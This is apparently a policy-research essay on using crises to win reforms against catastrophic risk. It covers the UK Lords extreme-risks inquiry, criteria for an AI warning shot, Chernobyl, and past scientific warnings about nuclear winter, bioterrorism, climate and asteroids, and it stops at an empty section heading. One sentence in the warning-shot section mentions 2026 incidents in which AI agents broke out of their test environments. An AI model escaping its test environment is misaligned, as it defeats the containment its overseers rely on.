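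When the pandemic began, the group's staff turned to how Britain prepares for disasters in general. They placed an article in a national newspaper and asked the House of Lords for a special committee on risk. Sam Hilton, who ran the group's office and posted as weeatquince (2020), reports in *APPG on Future Generations impact report* that the astronomer Martin Rees and 16 other members of the group supported the request, and that the Lords agreed to it. It was one of only three such committees that year. The group had spent about £38,000 on all its work over the previous 15 months, enough for roughly one full-time employee.

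The group already had many of the things the strategy calls for. Its membership had grown from 23 parliamentarians to 75 in about a year, Rees was its sponsoring peer, and its staff had been studying risk management. It also wanted a general investigation, which Hilton thought nobody else was calling for because other people were concentrating on pandemics.

### What the Lords recommended

The committee began work in October 2020 and heard from 85 witnesses. Researchers who had studied extreme risks for years now had an official audience. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues pointed out that pandemics had also seemed remote to most people before 2020. They asked the committee to make sure that government assessments could handle global catastrophic and existential risks, and referred it to proposals they had already published on AI, biotechnology and other dangers.

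The committee's report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), called the government's system secretive, centralised and biased against unlikely but very harmful events. The 2017 risk register had suggested that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. The committee's main proposals were:

- an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to audit the country's preparations;
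- a target for spending on resilience, because Treasury rules discouraged spending on prevention;
- risk assessments that look five years ahead instead of two, with an additional 15-year assessment for unlikely and long-running dangers;
- publication of the secret national assessment, except where that would directly harm national security;
- a new biological security strategy, since the government had never fully carried out the 2018 one.

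In the first 19 answers of the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), ministers accepted eight recommendations, agreed with the "principle" of nine and rejected two. They refused to make operators of essential infrastructure publish audited continuity plans, or to pay volunteers for missed work. In accepting several recommendations, they described work that was already under way. When the committee asked them to restore a sub-committee on threats and hazards, which the government had closed shortly before COVID-19, they replied that they had already created a new one.

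Ministers postponed a decision on the independent office until they had seen other reviews, including the public inquiry into COVID-19. In July 2024 the inquiry's chair said the most important of its ten recommendations was to create an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers also avoided this recommendation.

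### What the government adopted

Some changes did follow. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office separated the staff who prepare for disasters from those who respond to them, and in December 2023 a minister gave Parliament the first annual statement on resilience, according to the UK Government (2023). A new Resilience Framework included many of the committee's themes, though Arbuthnot complained it was "shy" about independent challenge.

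Five years after the campaign, *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025) found that risk assessment had noticeably improved, but that there had been minimal progress on accountability and no public change to the spending rules. The government assessed some risks in its public register over five years instead of two, although Mengesha and colleagues report that a two-year limit still applies to emerging risks. The register still omitted very large volcanic eruptions and AI catastrophes. The government mostly adopted changes that its own officials could carry out, and avoided those that would have given outsiders power over it or committed the Treasury to spending more.

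In November 2026 another Lords committee asked for a Chief Resilience Officer and a firmer legal basis for the local forums that plan for emergencies (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). The 2021 committee had made very similar requests. The new House of Lords report, *Are we ready?*, describes the government as apparently complacent and its plans as largely out of date.

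It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the group. When Arbuthnot opened the 2023 debate, he credited Rees with the idea of the committee and did not mention the group. The staff also sent officials a paper on risk management, and in March 2021 the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, Brian and Hilton (2021) estimated that the group had done 85 per cent of the outside work behind this promise, and that there was a 67 per cent chance the government would not have made it otherwise. They admitted that their easy success might mean officials had been planning a review anyway. In 2025, Hilton assessed the review and the Lords committee together, put the group's share at 50 per cent and lowered the impact from "high" to "medium". These are the staff's guesses about their own work, but they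 are unusually frank, and few campaigns reassess their impact later.

The group's experience also shows how slowly this kind of opportunity develops. The committee reported 20 months after Britain's first lockdown, and the framework took another year. Hilton concluded that after a government commits to a policy change, somebody has to keep pressing until it happens. Other organisations, especially the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, did much of that later work.

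One of the group's staff thought the wider field had wasted the moment. In a forum discussion during the inquiry, the staff member imagined everyone who worried about humanity's long-term future spending a year or two on lessons from COVID-19. Instead, a few organisations had written reports or submitted evidence, more slowly than expected, and funders seemed uninterested in paying for more. The staff member acknowledged having looked for such funding, but the complaint is still plausible, since one full-time worker's modest request had produced a year-long inquiry.

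### What a useful AI warning shot would look like

People who worry about AI often expect a warning shot to do for their subject what COVID-19 did for pandemics. Researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI have published eight criteria for an event that would produce an adequate response. Seven concern the event itself. They applied the criteria to several scenarios, including these two:

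| The event must be | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on power or water supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible | Plausible, as similar attacks have happened |
| Early enough to act on | Doubtful, as the outbreak could overwhelm governments | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, as people may get used to worsening attacks |
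| Unexpected | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Followed by a backlash against AI development | Unlikely | Doubtful, as people may want AI for defence |

The eighth criterion is that a legitimate response already exists, with well-placed people to argue for it. Meeting it depends on preparation, so the researchers did not use it to compare events.

The backlash criterion is the hardest to meet. After a pandemic, governments would want AI to help design vaccines. Military uses have the same problem. Ukraine's general staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent, which makes other countries want their own. The researchers conclude that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response, and that governments should act now.

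Their standard is high because they want to stop the technology. Someone who wanted only compulsory reporting of AI accidents would not need the public to turn against AI, and could use a much smaller event. The AI incidents of 2026, in which agents broke out of their test environments, might be enough to get a reporting rule passed without being nearly enough for a ban.

### Chernobyl

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, reviewed past disasters to see when warning shots lead to international agreements. It found five helpful conditions: an existing institution with the right expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and a ready-to-use solution. The Chernobyl nuclear accident met all five.

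The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing until two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation and Swedish pressure made Moscow admit the accident. The fallout, whose source nobody could seriously dispute, had reached Scandinavia and Germany, so foreign governments had a direct interest in what happened next. The accident also exposed a specific gap in the law, since no country had a duty to warn its neighbours about a release of radiation.

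The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was well placed to fill that gap. It had nuclear experts and people who knew how to draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. A conference called by either side in the Cold War would have raised much more suspicion. Soviet leaders had also begun to promise greater openness, and in August they gave the agency a full account of the accident. Within five months of the explosion, countries agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Treaties often take years, and even the treaty banning landmines, which used a deliberately fast process, took 14 months.

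The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, an earlier and smaller accident, had also helped. In response, the American nuclear industry created an institute to inspect plants and compare their safety records. No treaty followed, because hardly any radiation escaped and the United States could correct the faults itself. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world formed an international association that copied the institute's methods. This gives AI researchers a reason to use minor incidents to build working institutions, even national or voluntary ones.

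Chernobyl is a weaker precedent for stopping a dangerous technology. The two conventions cover what countries should do after an accident, so neither would have prevented the explosion. The AI equivalent would be a duty to tell other governments when a dangerous system escapes, which is far less restrictive than an international ban on superintelligence. AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA, and the countries leading its development see each other as rivals.

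The same conditions did not produce the same result again, even in nuclear power. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap. The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap and cannot predict what will happen. There are too few cases to tell which of the five mattered most.

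### If the first event is the last

A plan for use after a catastrophe is worthless if nobody survives to use it. A less severe disaster might still leave governments too weak to do anything except deal with the damage, while AI companies carry on much as before. If the chance of an accident that is both alarming and survivable is only 10 per cent, preparation in the earlier example adds less than 1.5 percentage points instead of 7.

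Defenders of the strategy can reply that a finished proposal is also useful before a crisis, such as when a new government takes office or a ministry reviews its plans. The parliamentary group's paper on risk management contributed to a general review of British security and foreign policy, and a senior official thanked Hilton for the contribution. This reply works for modest reforms, but the objection still holds for measures that governments would consider only after a serious scare. Anyone who expects AI to give little warning has a strong reason to campaign openly now.

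The strategy can also make its supporters sound as if they want a disaster. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, said of a possible warning shot, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." Most people who prepare for crises don't want one, but officials who heard that remark might be less willing to trust the next AI researcher who contacted them.

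### Wrong causes and bad laws

A crisis may also lead to action against the wrong target. If armed robots attacked a crowd, the public might blame the police force or the manufacturer and overlook the company that developed the underlying AI. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus, investigators might never find out, because the company might not have kept the conversation or might prefer to hide it. If an enemy ordered an AI-assisted attack during an international conflict, people would be angry mainly at the enemy.

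Researchers can reduce this problem by getting rules on evidence adopted before a crisis. A law requiring AI companies to keep certain records and open them to investigators after an accident would make it easier to identify the cause. Researchers can also write proposals that make sense under several explanations. For example, better laboratory security and better surveillance of animal diseases are worth having while scientists argue about where COVID-19 began. But neither approach can stop politicians from choosing the explanation that suits them.

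Another danger is that frightened legislators may hastily pass laws that are expensive or poorly targeted, and hard to repeal. After Three Mile Island, American reactors became safer but also more expensive to build and run, and regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012, although the accident had caused no immediate deaths. Opponents of nuclear power may think this a good result, but people who wanted more low-carbon electricity would disagree.

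Legislators will act in haste after a crisis whether or not a proposal is ready, and one that experts have criticised for several years is likely to be better than one that officials write over a weekend. Its drafters can include an expiry date so that Parliament has to review the law when people are calmer. However, a crisis may help a bad proposal pass as easily as a good one, and people who have spent years on a plan will be tempted to see every accident as a reason for it. They need to decide beforehand which events would not justify it.

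Proposals also go out of date. The parliamentary group interviewed senior decision-makers for a study of long-term policymaking but never published it, and by 2025 the near-final draft needed rewriting. The group was also fragile. In early 2024 a family emergency called away its only remaining employee, and there was no money for a replacement. The group lost its official status that March and did not hold events again until November 2025, so it would have had no staff to respond to a crisis in the intervening twenty months.

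## Whether scientific warnings move governments before a disaster

Preparing for the next crisis is the obvious strategy if governments ignore warnings until a disaster happens. Many people who work on catastrophic risk believe that they do. But scientists have warned governments about several worldwide dangers since the 1970s, with very different results. Four of these warnings are well enough documented to compare:

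| Danger | Who gave the warning | Main route | Event that helped | What governments did before any major disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric scientists and Carl Sagan | Magazines, television, Congress | None | Signed arms treaties, for reasons historians dispute |
| Bioterrorism | Microbiologists and health officials | Private meetings with officials and the president | Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | Paid for training, planned a drug stockpile |
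| Climate change | Climate scientists | Journals, conferences, Congress | Hot summer of 1988 | Set up a scientific panel |
| Asteroids | Astronomers | Congressional committees, NASA studies | Comet impact on Jupiter, 1994 | Searched for large asteroids |

Much of what is known about these cases comes from people who took part. Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed seven people about nuclear winter, seven about bioterrorism and six about climate change. Most had helped to discover or publicise the danger, so they know what happened in the meetings but are poorly placed to judge their own influence. The four warnings are also famous, and historians would probably not have written about a scientist whom every official ignored, so these cases can't show how often warnings succeed.

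### Nuclear winter

In 1982 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, later known by their initials as TTAPS, used computer models to estimate what a nuclear war would do to the climate. They had studied planetary atmospheres, including the effects of dust storms. They calculated that after a large war, smoke and dust from burning cities could circle the earth within two weeks and cut sunlight to a few per cent of its normal level. Land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C, and harvests could fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

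Sagan, an astrophysicist with a popular television series, announced the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983, eight weeks before *Science* published the study. In the *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence required, since the world had fewer than 3,000 cities with at least 100,000 people. Writing for policymakers in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for reducing arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size.

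The publicity made the theory famous but also made it easier to attack. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) described Sagan as the "leading prophet" of a publicity campaign for disarmament. One scientist interviewed by Schoch-Spana and colleagues thought that having Sagan as the public face of the theory "automatically made people suspect it". The choice of scenarios also made the theory more vulnerable. TTAPS used a war of 5,000 megatons as its reference case, while a companion study by biologists used 10,000, partly to impress decision-makers.

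Other scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider predicted a "nuclear autumn", which would be serious but less catastrophic. Michael MacCracken, who worked on global climate models, told Retro Report that the models showed a climatic effect, but nothing like Sagan's. Meanwhile, a large international project supported the basic theory. The experts disagreed mostly about how bad a nuclear winter would be, but some of the scientists involved thought the public took this as doubt about whether it would happen.

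The theory also had opponents inside the government it was meant to persuade. Ronald Reagan's administration was expanding the American nuclear arsenal and planning a missile defence. Three members of TTAPS worked for NASA, which threatened to withdraw their research funding. One scientist recalled that a NASA administrator phoned the night before a 1982 conference to forbid a presentation of the findings. Another lost a defence grant because the research "supported nuclear winter theory".

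The administration eventually accepted that nuclear winter was a real possibility. But as the historian Lawrence Badash explains in a piece published by Zeringue (2009), it claimed that its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war, and therefore nuclear winter. A government can therefore believe a scientific warning and still reject the scientists' remedy. Research money ran out, and the theory lost more support when oil wells burned in Kuwait in 1991 without causing a full nuclear winter. Scientists revived the subject in the mid-2000s, when new models suggested that even a small nuclear war could have serious regional effects.

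The best evidence that the warning affected policy comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet decisions on nuclear weapons, and the physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified to this. Some researchers have also concluded that the theory influenced the American debate and found an audience in the Soviet Union. But a leader's later explanation can't show what would have happened without the theory. The two countries had already signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, which was far less than Sagan wanted. They dismantled tens of thousands of weapons as the Cold War ended, when they had many other reasons to do so.

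The prospect of nuclear winter also gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to worry about wars between other countries. One scientist recalled that delegates at the United Nations in 1989 were alarmed when they realised that a war between the superpowers could ruin their own countries. But most of their governments had no nuclear weapons, so they could not reduce the arsenals themselves.

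### Bioterrorism before and after the anthrax letters

People who warned about bioterrorism in the 1990s remember being ignored. One told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that it was hard to get appointments with senior congressional staff until 12 September 2001, when members of Congress began calling to ask about biosecurity. The hijackings the day before must have prompted those calls, because nobody had yet received a letter containing anthrax spores. Over the following weeks, such letters killed five people and infected 17 others. One interviewee thought the letters had achieved more than years of efforts to raise awareness.

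Government records and interviews with officials show that bioterrorism had already become an official priority several years before the 2001 anthrax letters (Wright 2006, *Terrorists and biological weapons*). In March 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. The cult had also tried and failed to use biological weapons. After Senate hearings on the attack, Congress approved $42.6 million in 1996 to prepare American cities for terrorism with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sum was small by Washington's standards, and the senators behind it had to work hard to get it.

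The microbiologist Joshua Lederberg argued that a biological attack on civilians could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, but that medical treatment could save many of the victims. Other scientists and officials joined his campaign, forming what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge gives them authority to define a problem for governments.

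Some of their methods were theatrical. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half the population of Washington. One of the bioterrorism specialists in the Johns Hopkins interviews called this demonstration "transformative". Wright calls Cohen's claim a wild overestimate and points out that he did not mention how hard anthrax is to prepare and spread. President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus released in New York, on the recommendation of the geneticist Craig Venter, and began asking officials whether such an attack could really happen.

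Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, still thought most departments were not taking the threat seriously. The national security adviser told Clarke to frighten the Cabinet. In March 1998 Clarke invited about forty senior officials to an exercise in which a made-up virus spread through California, and asked each department what it would do. Nobody discussed whether terrorists could make such a virus. On 10 April seven experts, most of them picked by Lederberg and his allies, briefed Clinton. They recommended spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. In May Clinton announced plans for a stockpile and for new research.

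Scientific warnings had therefore changed American policy before anyone in the United States died in a bioterrorist attack, and funding rose sharply after the attacks of 2001. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $24.4 billion of civilian biodefence funding in the fiscal years 2001 to 2005, about twelve times what Clinton's advisers had asked for over five years. Much of it went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as improving hospitals, but programmes devoted only to biodefence still received $6.4 billion, three times the advisers' request. Before the attacks, bioterrorism had accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, according to a statement published by the National Academies. Agres, in *Bioterrorism Projects Boost US Research Budget*, reports that about $1.5 billion of the agency's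 next annual increase after the attacks was for bioterrorism.

It is unclear whether the experts of the 1990s deserved to win the argument, because terrorists had rarely used biological weapons and those of September 2001 used aeroplanes. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only five in which terrorists had used or tried to use them. In one of the five, a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984, and nobody died. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that terrorists were still more likely to use bombs, and that no sound assessment of the threat supported the new spending. Paul Pillar, deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, complained that emergency exercises always involved chemical or biological weapons and never conventional ones.

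A lack of past attacks is weak evidence against a new kind of catastrophe, so the sceptics had not proved that the danger was small. But a bag of sugar or a thriller can make a false claim as vivid as a true one. Wright adds that six of the seven experts who briefed Clinton later benefited as members of, or advisers to, biotechnology companies with biodefence contracts. *Avoiding the Plague*, an assessment by the defence think tank CSBA, found that significant waste seemed to have accompanied the rapid rise in spending after the attack.

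### Climate change

Climate scientists had better measurements than the bioterrorism experts. By the 1970s, an observatory in Hawaii had recorded rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere for years. In 1981 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA reported in *Science* that the earth had warmed by 0.4°C over the past century, consistent with what they expected from carbon dioxide. Scientists held workshops and a World Climate Conference, and took their concerns to the United Nations. Schoch-Spana and colleagues say the conference produced little beyond a research programme and broad agreement that carbon dioxide might be causing the warming.

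The summer of 1988 was unusually hot in the United States. On 23 June Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect "is changing our climate now", and newspaper articles on the subject increased sharply. Hansen had been making much the same case for seven years. The evidence had become stronger since then, as scientists had found that gases other than carbon dioxide could make warming about twice as fast as expected. Still, the weather probably accounted for a good deal of the attention, since media coverage fell again as people forgot the heat.

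In 1988, scientists at a conference in Toronto called on governments to start cutting emissions, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the evidence. The panel has lasted and cost little to run, but cutting emissions was much harder. The climate treaty governments signed in 1992 set no binding limits, and Britain passed its climate law in 2008, twenty years after Hansen's testimony.

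Some of the six people interviewed about climate change blamed this on how remote the danger seemed. One remembered growing up knowing that a nuclear war could happen the next day, and said that global warming never felt like that. Remoteness can't be the only reason, because an asteroid impact is even more remote and governments did act on it. How much the remedy would disrupt matters at least as much. Accepting that climate change is dangerous threatens a country's main sources of energy, unlike accepting the danger of asteroids or infectious diseases.

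Fossil fuel companies had good reason to resist. According to Schoch-Spana and colleagues, they created think tanks, spread misleading messages and lobbied politicians. The sociologists McCright and Dunlap found that 159 of 224 publications on global warming by conservative American think tanks between 1990 and 1997 tried to discredit the case for concern. Opponents could also point to real scientific uncertainty. Early climate models were crude, and for a time solar activity seemed to match temperatures quite well. After the 1970s, however, solar activity declined while the earth kept warming.

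Scientists who spent decades raising the alarm are likely to blame their opponents for slow progress, but the publication count independently supports their account. The count doesn't show how much the opposition delayed policy, since governments might have hesitated anyway over a remedy that would raise energy prices for most of their voters.

### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs by filling the atmosphere with dust. Astronomers had begun their first major search for asteroids near the earth only seven years earlier. Congressman George Brown led Congress to ask NASA in 1991 to study the danger, according to the NASA scientist David Morrison. The resulting report proposed a "Spaceguard Survey" using a network of six new telescopes, which was never built. Landis, Johnson and Fast put the network's expected cost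 at about $50 million for equipment and another $10 to $15 million a year to run in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*.

In July 1994 the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. The impacts harmed nobody, but they showed that such collisions still happen. Brown's committee asked NASA for a plan to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. NASA started its programme in 1998, and could build on a study it had finished two years before the comet struck. This fits Kingdon's idea that a proposal may be ready before a policy window opens.

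Astronomers had another scare in early 1998, when initial calculations suggested that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the earth in 2028. NASA JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* recounts that a fuller analysis showed the earth had never been in danger. Tom Gehrels, who led an asteroid survey, told Phoenix New Times that the false alarm could impress Washington more than anything before it. The search for asteroids also kept the subject in the news. Background material for a later U.S. House hearing attributed part of the growing attention to close encounters with asteroids that the survey had discovered.

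In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) told a House subcommittee on 21 May that people should think about the danger but could "still sleep well at night". Clinton gave his speech on biological weapons the next day. His frightening warning attracted far more money than the astronomers' calm one, but the two campaigns differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to tone.

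NASA reached its earlier 90 per cent target at the end of 2010, a little late, with very little money and mostly refurbished telescopes. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* notes that neither Congress nor the administration tried to provide new funding for the survey, so NASA took money from other programmes. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Landis and colleagues report that over 60 per cent were still undiscovered after more than two decades of searching.

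As late as 2009, NASA was spending less than $4 million a year on the search for near-Earth objects, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history. That year the United States provided about $6 billion for civilian biodefence, about 1,500 times as much, excluding a large advance payment for medicines. Asteroid funding had risen to $40 million by 2014. According to the review, it rose because President Barack Obama's administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one, not because anyone had become more worried.

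A meteor explosion over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 may later have helped move the US government. NASA took on responsibility for planetary defence three years after the explosion, according to the official history by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg. By 2022 it was spending about $150 million a year, including the cost of a mission to test whether a spacecraft could change an asteroid's orbit. Yeomans worked on these asteroids for many years, so the history is partly a participant's account.

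### Why some warnings were easier to act on

The asteroid programme had three advantages. Astronomers could measure the danger, the remedy was cheap and specific, and hardly anybody stood to lose from it. The measurements also let officials show what the spending had achieved. If astronomers find 900 of 1,000 large asteroids near the earth and calculate that none of the 900 will hit it in the next century, the chance of an unexpected impact by a large asteroid falls by about 90 per cent. A minister who pays for pandemic preparations can rarely report such clear progress.

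Climate scientists could also measure the danger, but the remedy was expensive and had powerful opponents, and good measurements were evidently not enough to move governments. The bioterrorism experts could not measure the danger they warned about at all, but they asked for things a government knows how to buy, such as vaccines, and many agencies and companies stood to gain. Nobody could test the prediction of nuclear winter without fighting a nuclear war, and the remedy was for the superpowers to give up most of their nuclear weapons. This comparison suggests that the cost of the remedy and the strength of the opposition matter more than how well scientists can measure the danger. With only four cases, other explanations are possible, including the luck of having a supporter like Brown in charge of the right committee.

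Events, as well as evidence, helped scientists persuade governments. The asteroid campaign benefited from a comet hitting another planet, the bioterrorism campaign from a gas attack in Japan, and the climate campaign from a hot summer. None of these was the catastrophe that scientists were warning about. If events like these can be enough, researchers don't have to wait for the catastrophe itself. But the governments' responses were modest, and biodefence received many billions only after Americans had died.

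### Engineered pathogens and AI

Researchers who worry about engineered pathogens can't survey laboratories as astronomers survey the sky, because a dangerous virus is easy to hide. But they can offer affordable remedies, many of which also help against natural outbreaks. Sell and Watson calculated that 88 per cent of the biodefence budget proposed for 2014 was for programmes that also had other purposes, which may help explain why total funding stayed above $5 billion a year from 2006 onwards.

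Governments have restricted some research before any engineered outbreak. After scientists identified mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, critics warned that such work could cause a pandemic. The US government later stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS for three years, until it introduced a new oversight system in December 2017. A temporary halt to a small area of research is much easier to obtain than permanent limits on biotechnology, because those would have many more opponents.

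AI risk is harder to classify. Researchers can test existing systems and record accidents, so part of the danger is measurable. But the claim that future systems could cause human extinction is a forecast, and even people who accept that there is a danger can dispute its size, as scientists did with nuclear winter. The remedies also vary widely. Requiring companies to report accidents would, like the asteroid survey, cost little. A ban on superintelligence would threaten the plans of some of the world's richest companies, so its supporters should expect the kind of opposition that climate scientists met. The heads of several AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, which makes outright denial less likely, but they can still oppose particular laws.

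Governments might also respond to AI as the Reagan administration responded to nuclear winter, by accepting the danger and concluding that they need more of the technology. Lord Markham fears that North Korea would build superintelligence first if the West stopped, and that fear could easily lead to the same conclusion.

Warnings can also take too long to produce action. NASA began its asteroid programme 18 years after Alvarez's proposal, and anyone who expects superintelligence by the early 2030s would need a faster response. The bioterrorism campaign took only about three years to get from the Tokyo attack to a presidential policy. It succeeded mainly through a small group of experts with access to senior officials and the president, and sceptics inside the government had little influence. AI researchers who copy that approach may get a quick decision, but they will need to make sure somebody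 checks their claims.

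## How long public and media attention lasts after a crisis

Some events that helped scientists get a hearing did so only briefly. Newspapers wrote less about global warming once Americans had forgotten the hot summer of 1988. Anyone preparing a proposal for the next crisis needs to know whether interest will last for weeks, months or years. That depends on whose attention is measured and how.

### What polls, searches, news counts and hearings record

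Poll results depend heavily on the question. People can call any number of dangers a "major threat", but they have to choose when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem. A danger can therefore disappear from the answers to that question while most people still consider it serious.

Search data are less artificial because nobody prompts people to look up a disaster. Yeo and Knox (2019), in *Public Attention to a Local Disaster Versus Competing Focusing Events*, compared Google searches about a 2016 flood in Louisiana with searches about other disasters and events that competed for attention. But they used Google Trends, which shows interest relative to a peak rather than the number of searches. People may also stop searching because they have learned what they wanted to know.

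Counts of news stories measure what editors chose to print. Front-page space is fixed, so coverage of a crisis can shrink because an election has begun, even if readers still care about the crisis. Congressional hearings are the closest measure of the policy agenda, but they are slow. Walgrave and colleagues note that committees must announce a hearing at least a week ahead and generally need a few weeks to arrange one. Insurance records are a stricter test of public attention than any of these measures, because people have to pay for insurance.

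### Earthquakes and hurricanes in Congress

Birkland compared the politics of four kinds of disaster, partly by studying congressional testimony. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a 2005 lecture, Birkland attributed the amount of attention a disaster gets to its press coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, how many people speak up about it, and what they think of existing policy. This explanation worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes.

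Witnesses discussing a specific earthquake or hurricane talked mostly about disaster relief. When no specific disaster was under discussion, earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. Congress created the earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create one for wind damage until 2004.

Birkland's main explanation is that a large community of engineers and seismologists kept asking for earthquake precautions between disasters. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California passed a law on building near faults in 1972, one on hospital safety in 1973 and one creating a seismic safety commission in 1975. Birkland also traces two California laws passed in 1986 to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy.

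The two hazards differ in other ways too. Nobody can predict an earthquake, which makes people dread it more, and voters accept stronger buildings more readily than limits on where they may build. California also had several large earthquakes, so its experts seldom waited long for the next one, an advantage that specialists in catastrophic risk do not have.

The politics of industrial accidents are different because there is usually somebody to blame. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most disasters and accidents changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the competing explanations included an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. The spill mobilized a great many groups and changed policy more than the Three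 Mile Island nuclear accident did.

These comparisons suggest that congressional attention lasts longer when an organised group of experts has a specific programme to defend, but they don't show how many months attention lasts.

### Media storms

Walgrave and colleagues put numbers on the link between headlines and hearings. They counted a surge in coverage as a media storm if it met three conditions:

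- coverage of the topic rose by at least 150 per cent from one week to the next;
- the topic then took up at least 20 per cent of the front page;
- this lasted at least a week.

Between 1996 and 2006, the *New York Times* had 61 such storms about events in the United States, including the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina. The researchers compared 31,034 front-page stories with 15,435 hearings, month by month, across 16 domestic topics.

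When there was no media storm, a topic whose share of the front page rose by one percentage point over three months gained about 0.26 points in its share of congressional hearings. The gain was about 0.39 points with a storm in one of those months, and about twice the no-storm gain with storms in two. This is the sudden rush by politicians that Baumgartner and Jones described. It can happen without a national disaster. The court battle over whether to remove the feeding tube of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman, set off a media storm. Walgrave and colleagues think Congress would probably have held no hearings on the case without that storm.

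This result is limited, because in the same model storms also have a negative effect of their own. At equal levels of coverage, a topic with one stormy month gets more hearings than a topic with none only if both average more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months. The average topic gets about 3 per cent. A storm still helps by increasing coverage, but for most topics the total amount of coverage seems to matter more than how suddenly it arrives.

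The study's figures also suggest that one month's hearings have only a small effect on later months, although Walgrave and colleagues describe political attention as sticky. If a topic's share of hearings is ten points above normal in one month, the model predicts that this will raise its share by only about half a point the next month and by 0.8 points in the same month a year later. Hearings depend much more on whether newspapers keep covering the topic. Public concern in the previous month, measured by how many Americans named the topic as the country's most important problem, had no clear effect.

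It is hard to predict which events will set off a media storm. In later research, Boydstun and colleagues compared pairs of similar events where only one set off a storm. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, they concluded that a storm needs a dramatic event, a political climate in which people can connect it to current arguments, and enough free space in the news. Researchers can't control the event or the space in the news, but they can influence the political climate by explaining a danger to journalists before anything happens.

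### Hurricanes before and after COVID-19

Disasters may also be getting less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, compared Google searches over one year for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Search interest was significantly lower for both later groups. The paper attributes this to the pandemic, which brought so much information, misinformation and political division that disasters, and the stories campaigners tell about them, now attract less attention.

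It isn't surprising that people searched less for hurricanes during the pandemic, since they had another disaster to follow. The lower interest afterwards is harder to explain. It could be due to the numbness the paper describes, but the storms may also have been different. Stronger hurricanes attract far more attention than weaker ones that are just as deadly and destructive. With only six storms in each group, one very famous hurricane could change the comparison. People may also have started getting their news from video apps and chatbots instead of Google. The finding is a reason to plan for smaller bursts of public interest, but it needs to be confirmed with other kinds of disaster and other measures of attention.

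### Insurance after a flood

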